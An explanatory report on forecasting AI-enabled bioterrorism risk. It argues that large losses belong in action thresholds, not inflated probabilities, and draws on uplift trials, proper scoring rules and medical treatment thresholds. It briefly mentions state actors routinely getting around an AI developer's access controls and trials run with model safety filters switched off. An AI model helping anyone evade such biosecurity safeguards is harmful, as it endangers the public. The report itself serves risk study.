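# Should Unequal Losses Shape Probability Estimates of AI-Enabled Bioterrorism, or Only the Threshold for Action?

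## The question, and the two places where losses can enter

Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of a virus, bacterium or toxin to kill or frighten people. Researchers, governments and AI companies have asked whether large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make bioterrorism more likely by giving untrained people help they would otherwise need from an expert. An attack with a disease that spreads from person to person could kill millions. A precaution against an attack nobody was planning costs money, slows some research and annoys honest users of AI. Failing to act on a real threat would therefore do far more harm than acting on a false one.

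Anyone who estimates the probability of the threat must then choose where to account for that difference. They can raise the estimate above what the evidence alone supports because the possible loss is large. Or they can base the estimate only on the evidence and account for the loss when deciding what to do, so that governments and companies act at a lower probability than they would for a smaller danger.

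### What the number measures

This report concerns the annual chance that somebody deliberately causes an epidemic with mass casualties, and how much AI adds to that chance. Published definitions of such an epidemic differ. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts only epidemics that one to five people cause without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a "human-caused" epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which could include one caused by a laboratory accident. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question for forecasters, *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, covers both accidental and intentional releases.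 An epidemic that a lone attacker started and that killed 50,000 people within three years would meet Righetti's definition but not the Forecasting Research Institute's, so two forecasters who agree about the risks could still give different estimates if they used different definitions.

The probability that AI adds is the chance of such an epidemic with the AI available minus the chance in the same world with only search engines, textbooks and videos. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI reached certain levels of laboratory and planning help and nobody added further safeguards. Most experiments measure uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's performance on a task compared with other available tools. Uplift is narrower than the added chance of an epidemic, which also depends on whether the person wants to attack, obtains materials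 and escapes arrest, and whether the disease then spreads.

Righetti's model keeps these steps apart. Five quantities go into the probability: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could do the laboratory work, the share who would get past the police and other safeguards, the share who would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic. A sixth quantity is the loss, meaning the number of deaths if an epidemic takes hold, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million as a central figure, within a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The model doesn't cover the decision. Whether a developer should withhold an AI system, or a government should make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers, also depends on the downsides of those measures, and Righetti offers the estimates as an input to such choices.

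In ordinary speech, people don't separate the probability of an attack, the loss it would cause and the decision about what to do. Someone who calls the risk of AI-enabled bioterrorism "enormous" may mean that an attack is likely, that it would be terrible, or that someone should act now. Preventing an attack can be worth a great deal of money even if the attack is very unlikely.

### The umbrella

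A commuter who uses the weather forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella faces the same problem on a small scale. Suppose carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1 unit, whatever the weather, and walking home soaked is a loss of 10. Leaving the umbrella at home on a day when it rains is a miss, meaning a real threat that nobody acted on. Carrying it on a dry day is a false alarm. The loss asymmetry is the difference between the losses from these two mistakes.

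If the probability of rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella at home causes an average loss of 10 × *p*, and taking it causes a loss of 1. Taking it is therefore better whenever *p* is above 10%. This is the commuter's action threshold, the probability above which a measure is worth taking. If the commuter is also carrying a laptop, so that a soaking causes a loss of 50, the threshold drops to 2% but the probability of rain stays the same.

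The forecaster's job, by contrast, is to be calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains about one time in five. Suppose a forecaster feels sorry for wet commuters and announces 12% on days when the evidence supports 4%. This is inflation, which means stating a higher probability than the evidence supports because the outcome would be bad. The commuter without a laptop has a threshold of 10%, so on hearing 12% they take the umbrella. On such days, carrying it is a loss of 1 and prevents an average loss of only 0.4. The commuter had already accounted for the misery of a soaking when setting the threshold, and the forecaster has counted it again. The commuter with the laptop would have taken the umbrella at 4% anyway, so they gain nothing from the inflation.

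The result holds for any numbers, provided that people set their thresholds sensibly. Inflating the probability changes a decision only when the probability supported by the evidence is below the threshold and the stated one is above it. In those cases, the measure is not worth taking. Much of the disagreement is about whether people do set their thresholds sensibly.

### Erring high, or acting early

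People who favour erring high argue first that the evidence is weak. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic from a record of earlier ones, so an honest estimator ends up with a range, and any figure inside it is defensible. If one mistake could kill millions of people and the other would cost money and cause inconvenience, they argue, the estimator should pick from the top of the range, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than its expected traffic. They also doubt that ministers and executives behave like the commuter. Few of them work out an action threshold, and they may well treat "one percent a year" as never, in which case a correct estimate would protect nobody.

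People who favour a calibrated estimate agree that the stakes call for early action, but they want the stakes to affect the threshold and not the estimate, just as the bridge engineer adds a safety margin to the steel and not to the traffic forecast. This is partly because one estimate serves many users. A company that sells synthetic DNA may be considering whether to check its customers' identities, which is a fairly small burden. An AI developer may be considering whether to block a wide range of biology questions for everyone, including medical researchers, which is a much larger one. Each needs its own threshold to compare with the same unaltered probability. An estimator who doubles a figure because a million people might die also has no rule for how much to raise it when ten million might. And a reader who sees 3% cannot tell whether the evidence supports 3%, or supports 1% and the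 author raised it out of fear.

The remaining problem is the minister who treats a one percent probability as zero, and the calibrated camp has a weaker answer to it. Estimators can be asked to report the losses and the threshold for action alongside the probability, so that the minister also learns that, say, a tenth of a percent would already justify the measure. Arguments about probability can't settle whether officials would then act on that information.

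An intermediate view is that estimators cannot keep losses out of their work completely. Before there is a number, somebody has to choose which events count, which studies to trust, how strong a result must be to be reported as a finding, and when to stop looking. An estimator who accepts uplift only after seeing it in a real laboratory will make more misses, while one who accepts good scores on a written test will raise more false alarms. No standard of proof is neutral, and it is reasonable to consider how much harm each mistake would do when making these choices. On this view, losses enter the estimate through the handling of evidence. A person can hold this view and still reject outright any inflation of the final figure, such as multiplying it by three because the outcome is frightening.

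### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI developers now treat their strongest models as able to help novices with known biological weapons. In December 2025 OpenAI still described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of giving such help, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview of the debate from early 2026. By the autumn, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reported that developers and government AI institutes regard a major AI-enabled attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe five cases between December and August in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped users whose work could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic took these cases as evidence that state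 actors of concern run significant research with both peaceful and military uses and routinely get around its access controls, but not as a sign that attacks with Claude's help were imminent. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years.

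Bioterrorist attacks remain very rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. The deadliest in the modern United States, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, in a country that now trains nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year. Attacks may be rare because hardly anyone, skilled or not, wants to carry one out, in which case AI help would change little. But if some people want to and cannot, AI help could change a lot. Batalis pointed out that with so few cases, it is hard to tell whether knowledge is the barrier.

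Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public research and concluded that it did not support popular fears. The studies that compared AI with ordinary internet access, and reported their statistics properly, had found no significant uplift in planning an attack. Planning is also only an early stage, and an attacker then needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill. Peppin and colleagues called the harm "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that dismissing it would be irresponsible. That December, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They held that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and struggle to write down, and so risk creating "a false sense of security".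 In their own conversations with three models from 2024, they judged the laboratory guidance accurate enough to help a motivated user develop a weapon. The evidence that Peppin and colleagues reviewed covers models only up to early 2025, and Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote but did not watch a novice try to use it.

Two experiments with novices, published in February 2026, seem at first to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience hard computer-based problems. Those with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory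 for eight weeks. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group with only the internet. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both results from the laboratory trial can be quoted accurately, but a reader who fears a missed threat more than a false alarm will quote the 1.4 rather than the completion rates, and a reader with the opposite fear will do the reverse. Holders of the intermediate view have this kind of influence in mind.

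Later work has changed how the laboratory result is interpreted. One natural explanation was that the novices had good instructions but lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill to carry them out. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this explanation combines different kinds of skill. They argued that novices can learn basic bench skills fairly quickly, but that the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop and remains a real obstacle. Nine days later, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, though it soundly measured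 those of mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues think that new trials could find greater uplift, but this forecast still needs to be confirmed in a laboratory.

Forecasts in this field have missed in both directions. Most of the experts and generalist forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to finish the laboratory trial, about five times the share that did. Two large errors in opposite directions don't establish a habit of underestimating AI, which people who favour erring high sometimes cite. If forecasters did have that habit, correcting for it would be calibration whatever the size of the loss, because it would bring the estimate closer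 to the evidence.

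## Stating the probability and scoring it

Every published probability of an AI-enabled epidemic is a judgement, because biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks as "effectively zero". Cybersecurity experts, by contrast, can base a forecast on decades of recorded breaches. Some researchers ask a group of people for the probability of the whole epidemic, while others divide it into steps and estimate each one.

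### Where the numbers come from

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then to estimate it again for a series of hypothetical AI capabilities. The median expert estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The generalists, often called superforecasters because of their strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the study, reports that 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

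The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

AI passed that virology test in April 2025, so the experts' estimate should now be 1.5% if their earlier answers are taken literally. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, the median was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The two groups and the two definitions differ somewhat, but the result is a reason to be careful with answers to "what would you think if" questions, because people may expect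 a test score to change their minds more than it does.

Righetti worked step by step, using past attacks, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. In the AI scenario, a controlled trial would have to show that an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, and expert judges would have to rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The number of people able to engineer a virus would then rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

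Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year with the AI help, and Righetti values the additional 12,000 at about $100 billion. These figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no such epidemic. Righetti's 90% ranges for the annual probability are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it, or 8,000 expected deaths a year in the AI scenario.

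Individual estimates vary widely even where the medians agree. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, two hundred times as high. Williams reported a similar gap in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Seven biorisk experts gave a median chance of 1.01% that pathogens would drive humanity to extinction by 2100, while the median among 77 superforecasters was 0.012%. The organisers had recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, so those experts were probably more worried than most of their profession. Participants also disagreed about what to count towards a historical rate. Some wanted to include attempted or suspected uses of biological weapons, but most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, and for most of the questions on biological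 weapons there were none.

Newer estimates cover AI-related catastrophes of any kind, not just biological ones, but with death tolls thousands of times higher than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models, whose median for a similar event was 0.47% by the end of 2030.

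*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher estimates from a different group of 272 experts. For 18 of 24 AI risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if business continued as usual. But the study counted any financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, and it grouped biological weapons with other weapons and cyberattacks. The 2025 estimates and the follow-up survey remain the most direct evidence on AI-enabled bioterrorism.

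### Grading a probability

A single outcome can't refute any probability between zero and one, so a 2028 without an epidemic won't show that 0.3% was right or 5% was wrong. Statisticians grade forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome, and compare the average penalty over many forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and states the probability *q*. Two common rules are:

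- **Brier score:** the penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't.
- **Logarithmic score:** the penalty is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Under both rules, a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty should state exactly what they believe. For the Brier score, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

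The forecaster controls only *q*, which appears only in the first term on the right. That term is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

and its slope as *q* changes is (*q* − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]. The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the penalty is again lowest at *q* = *p*. A rule under which forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe is called a proper scoring rule.

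Suppose the true annual chance of an epidemic is 1%. One forecaster states 1%, another inflates it fivefold to 5%, and a third understates it fivefold as 0.2%.

| Stated probability | Log penalty, year without an epidemic | Log penalty, year with an epidemic | Expected log penalty | Excess over honesty (log) | Excess over honesty (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.0020 | 6.215 | 0.0641 | 0.0081 | 0.000064 |
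| 1% | 0.0101 | 4.605 | 0.0560 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0513 | 2.996 | 0.0807 | 0.0247 | 0.0016 |

The forecaster who says 5% scores better than the others in the rare year with an epidemic, but worse in the other 99 years out of 100. On average, the overstatement adds 0.0247 to the log penalty, about three times as much as the understatement does. This difference comes only from the shape of the logarithm and the rarity of the event. The formula doesn't include deaths or costs, so the result doesn't mean that overstating the risk does three times as much harm to the public.

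The choice of scoring rule still matters for rare events. A forecaster who says an epidemic is impossible, when the true chance is 1%, adds only 0.0001 to their expected Brier penalty. Under the logarithmic score, their expected penalty is infinite because they gave zero probability to an event that could happen. The Brier score therefore barely distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 0% forecast, a difference that matters a great deal for pandemics.

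### Why unequal losses don't break the rule

The penalty for a wrong forecast should not be made larger when an epidemic happens, even though missing an epidemic is much worse than preparing for one that never comes. If the Brier penalty were ten times as large in that case, a forecaster who believed the probability was *p* would do best by stating 10*p* / (10*p* + 1 − *p*). Someone who believed the chance was 1% would therefore state 9.2%. Users who knew about the factor of ten could convert the 9.2% back to 1%, in which case the extra weight would have achieved nothing, but users who didn't know would think an epidemic was about nine times as likely as the forecaster believed.

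In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish described a way to include the losses without this side effect. Suppose a user takes a precaution whenever the stated probability is above their action threshold, *t*. We can choose units so that a false alarm gives them a loss of *t* and a miss gives them a loss of 1 − *t*. A user with a threshold of 1% then regards a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the forecaster states their honest belief, a user with any threshold takes the precaution exactly when it has the lower expected loss. So if we add up the losses of many such users, with any positive weights, the expected total is lowest when the forecaster is honest. Schervish also showed the converse, that under mild conditions every proper scoring rule is a weighted mix of the losses from simple decisions like these.

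A DNA company and an AI developer might use the same forecast. The company would check its customers' identities at any probability above 0.5%, and the developer would block a wide range of biology questions at any probability above 3%. If the forecaster believes the probability is 1% and reports 1%, the company acts and the developer doesn't, which is right for both. If the forecaster reports 5% instead, the developer also acts, and its expected loss rises by 0.02, the difference between 1% and its 3% threshold. If the forecaster reports 0.2%, the company doesn't act, and its expected loss rises by 0.005.

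Suppose the company's decision matters a hundred times as much because its precaution protects more people, so we multiply its losses by 100 in the score. Understating the probability then produces a loss of 0.5, while overstating it still produces a loss of 0.02. Although the score now penalizes one error much more than the other, the forecaster still gains nothing by moving from 1% to 5%. With only two users, any stated probability between 0.5% and 3% would score equally well. If the weight is spread over every threshold, only stating the exact belief gives the best expected score.

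The Brier score is the mix in which all thresholds have equal weight. In the logarithmic score, the weight at threshold *t* is 1 / [*t*(1 − *t*)], so a decision with a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 50%. This is why the logarithmic score is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors near zero. A health agency whose precautions all have thresholds between 0.1% and 5% could commission a score that puts most of its weight on that range. The agency would be using its losses to decide which errors to penalize most, and its forecasters would still have no reason to inflate their probabilities.

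### When the forecast is a quantity

Unequal losses do change the best single figure to give for an uncertain quantity. Suppose a health ministry must order vaccine doses and believes demand is equally likely to be any amount from zero to 10 million. If running short by one dose is nine times as bad as having one left over, the ministry should order the amount that has a 90% chance of being enough. That is 9 million doses, although average demand is 5 million.

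Tilmann Gneiting set out the general theory in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* in 2011. The best single figure is the mean if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median if the penalty is the size of the error. If errors in one direction are penalized more heavily, as with the vaccines, the best figure shifts to make those errors less likely. Gneiting therefore argued that anyone who requests a single figure should say in advance how they will score it, or which feature of the distribution they want. A ministry that publishes "9 million" should call it an order or a 90th percentile, so that readers don't mistake it for the expected demand.

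This result may partly explain the appeal of erring high. An estimator who puts the annual probability between 0.15% and 13% could treat the probability as the uncertain quantity, note that underestimating it would be worse, and choose a figure near the top, as the ministry did. But the probability of an event already accounts for the estimator's uncertainty. Suppose an estimator gives a 45% chance that the annual risk is 0.1%, a 45% chance that it is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 10%. In a thousand situations like this, about 15 epidemics would occur, so the calibrated probability is 1.5%, the weighted average of the three. Choosing 10% would inflate the estimate, and a proper score would penalise that.

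The average is also higher than the middle value of 1%. People who favour erring high are right that a small chance that the risk is very large should raise the stated probability, and that an estimator who reports the middle of a lopsided range will tend to understate the danger. This correction depends only on the evidence and would be the same if the event were harmless.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median across its participants, so a few people with very high estimates barely affect the result. An average would give them more influence, including any who were careless with small percentages. Proper scoring rules don't settle whether the median or the average is better, because different people's answers are not one person's set of weighted possibilities.

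### Fifty-six quiet years

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters score best on average by reporting their true probabilities, but for rare events it can take decades of results to show whose probabilities are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 1% and another puts it at 5%. The first gives a year without an epidemic a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.95, so such a year favours the first by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. After *n* years without an epidemic, the factor is (0.99 / 0.95)ⁿ, which takes 56 years to reach ten to one. Reaching the same ratio between 0.3% and 1.5%, the two main figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, would take about 190 years.

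A single epidemic would favour the 5% forecaster by five to one and cancel the evidence from 39 years without one. The calculation also assumes that the annual chance stays constant for decades, even though new AI models appear every few months.

Scoring forecasters over a short period can also favor the wrong one. If the true chance of an epidemic is 1% a year, about nine decades in ten will pass without one. In those decades, a forecaster who said 0.2% will score better than one who honestly said 1%, and one who said zero will score best. An employer who promoted the forecaster with the best ten-year record would usually promote someone who understated the risk.

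*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, calls calibration against real outcomes "a key unresolved challenge". The participants discussed replacing scarce and expensive human experts with AI models that simulate them, but the human estimates used to judge those models are themselves uncertain, since groups of experts disagree. AI forecasters do have a track record on other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that such tests haven't yet covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk. The AI models on the institute's dashboard also disagree, with estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

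### Scoring forecasts of a laboratory trial

Researchers can get an answer sooner by asking forecasters about something that bears on the risk and will be known within months. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the non-profit Active Site in the summer of 2025, gave them an opportunity to do this. Active Site randomly assigned 76 novices to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

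The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave them no instructions beyond safety training, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used to carry genes into cells. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure of success.

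Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a difference that just missed statistical significance by the usual standard. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a larger share of people reaching the step in 21 cases. So few people finished that the main result is hard to interpret. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit.

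Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Most overestimated the novices. The median superforecaster predicted that 8% of the internet group and 16% of the AI group would finish. The median virologist predicted 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Knowing how to do the work seems to have helped little in predicting how beginners would do, though the forecasting groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

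The superforecasters' advantage was also mostly in predicting how hard the tasks were. They did little better at predicting the effect of AI, which matters more for the added risk. Their median forecasts with and without AI differ by 8 percentage points, and the virologists' differ by 10. Both groups expected a clear benefit from AI that the main result didn't show.

Parry and colleagues ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial, using a scoring rule for forecasts stated as ranges. Ten of the top 15 were superforecasters and the other five were biosecurity experts. The median outbreak estimate among these 15 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. This is only a weak reason to prefer the lower figure, because all 12 questions concerned one trial in which the novices did unexpectedly badly. The ranking would therefore favour anyone who tends to give low numbers,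 whether or not they understand epidemics.

The survey also tested how people respond to evidence. A consistent forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Someone who would raise their estimate after an alarming trial must therefore lower it after a reassuring one. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents' median estimate was 0.7% if a future trial were to find that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded.

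These answers are useful because people gave them before anyone could know the next trial's result. If a new trial finds a fivefold benefit, an official can compare the estimates that follow with the 0.7% that forecasters gave in advance, and ask for an explanation if they are much higher. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one team member's lessons from the trial, including the value of registering predictions beforehand. The author proposed running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as some of the written tests AI developers already use, and the main obstacle was finding people able to run it.

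The same author warned that trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them. Participants may be slow to learn to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. The trial also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Accurate forecasts of such trials would therefore support only part of an estimate of the probability of bioterrorism. Williams noted that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-term questions, and that nobody knows whether their skill carries over to distant ones.

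The respondents' median forecast is that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. New trials could test these forecasts, but not the estimate of how many capable people would try to start an epidemic. Righetti puts that number at between 0.01 and 0.3 per million in a year, depending on their training. A tenfold error in that estimate would change the final probability by about as much as the whole effect of AI in the model.

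## Setting the action threshold from the losses

Officials don't always need a precise probability to make a sound decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the annual chance of an epidemic is above 0.01%, a government should take it whether the true chance is 0.1% or 1%. The government does need to know the threshold, but it can work that out before anyone has estimated the probability, using what the precaution costs, how well it works and how bad an epidemic would be.

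Medical researchers have studied thresholds of this kind for half a century. In 1975 two doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a formula for how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient who may not have it.

### The treatment threshold

A doctor with no more tests to order can treat or not treat, and the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the formula using two differences between these outcomes. The benefit, *B*, is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm, *H*, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it, for example because of side effects. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment brings an average gain of *pB* and an average loss of (1 − *p*)*H*. The doctor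 should therefore treat when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 1% if it is 99 times the harm. When treatment can prevent death, *B* is large and the threshold is low. The seriousness of the disease has no effect on *p*, which depends on the patient's symptoms and on how common the disease is among similar patients.

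A teaching example in *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information* concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. On a scale where 1 is the best outcome, a patient with a clot scores 0.990 with treatment and 0.750 without it. A patient without a clot scores 0.992 with treatment and 1 without it. Treatment therefore has a benefit of 0.240 for a patient with a clot and a harm of 0.008 for a patient without one, so the threshold is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.240), or 3.2%.

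Among 1,000 patients who each have a 3.2% chance of a clot, about 32 have one and 968 don't. Treating them all gains 32 × 0.240 for the patients with clots and loses 968 × 0.008 for the others. Both come to about 7.7, so at this probability it makes no difference whether the doctor treats. At 5%, the doctor is right to treat everyone, even though 19 of every 20 patients won't have a clot, and can do so without telling any of them that they probably have one.

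### Testing before treating

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which produces two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

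A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the doctor in the embolism example has a harmless test that detects 90% of clots and gives a false positive in 10% of patients without one. A positive result then multiplies the odds of a clot by nine, and a negative result divides them by nine. (The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.) Treatment is worthwhile when the odds are better than 1 to 30, the ratio of harm to benefit. The test can therefore change the decision only if the odds start between 1 to 270 and 9 to 30, which are probabilities of 0.37% and 23%. Below that range, the doctor shouldn't treat even after a positive result, and above it, the doctor should treat even after a negative one. The formula in Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* gives the same lower limit.

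A patient with a 10% chance of a clot is above the treatment threshold of 3.2%, so without a test the doctor should treat. With the test, a negative result would reduce the chance to 1.2% and spare the patient an unnecessary drug. If the test were risky, the range of probabilities that justified testing would shrink at both ends.

A government considering a costly safeguard against AI-enabled bioterrorism can also pay for more evidence first. The forecasters who had lowered their median estimate to 0.2% after the Active Site trial said that a clearly alarming result in a future trial would raise it to 0.7%. Such a trial could change the decision on a safeguard with a threshold of 0.5%, but not on one with a threshold of 0.05% or 5%. Waiting for the result is also risky, because new AI models may appear in the meantime. That risk narrows the range of thresholds at which a trial is worth waiting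 for, just as the risk of a test narrows the range in which the test is worth doing.

### How doctors estimate and decide

Doctors seem to respond to the balance of harm and benefit. *How do physicians decide to treat* reports how 41 doctors responded to different versions of the same cases. In the basic version, 40 of them would have treated a pulmonary embolism. Only 16 would have treated it in a version designed to raise the treatment threshold, and all 41 would have in a version designed to lower it. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, the numbers were 27, 8 and 36, in the same order.

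Emergency doctors have also combined fairly accurate estimates with a low threshold for action. *Physicians Estimates of the Probability of Myocardial Infarction* (Tierney, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 1986) followed 492 patients who arrived with chest pain. The doctors sent 149 of them to intensive care, including 53 of the 61 who were having a heart attack. *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (Dawson, 1995), a review of research on medical judgement, describes these doctors' probabilities as generally well calibrated, though too high between 30% and 70%. The doctors accepted almost two false alarms for every heart attack they caught, without needing to believe that most of their patients were having one.

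In other settings, doctors' estimates have been far too high. Dawson cites a 1985 study by Roy Poses and colleagues in which experienced doctors gave adults with sore throats, on average, a 62% chance of streptococcal infection, which antibiotics can treat. Only 8% of the patients had it. In another study, only 20% of patients given a 90% chance of pneumonia by their doctors had it.

For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of four patients and estimated the chance of disease before and after a test. The researchers compared these estimates with the best figures they could find in published studies.

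| Condition | Chance before the test: published evidence | Chance before the test: median answer | Chance after a positive test: published evidence | Chance after a positive test: median answer | Would treat after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 99.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% | – |
| Restricted blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% | 78.1% |
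| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% | 71.1% |

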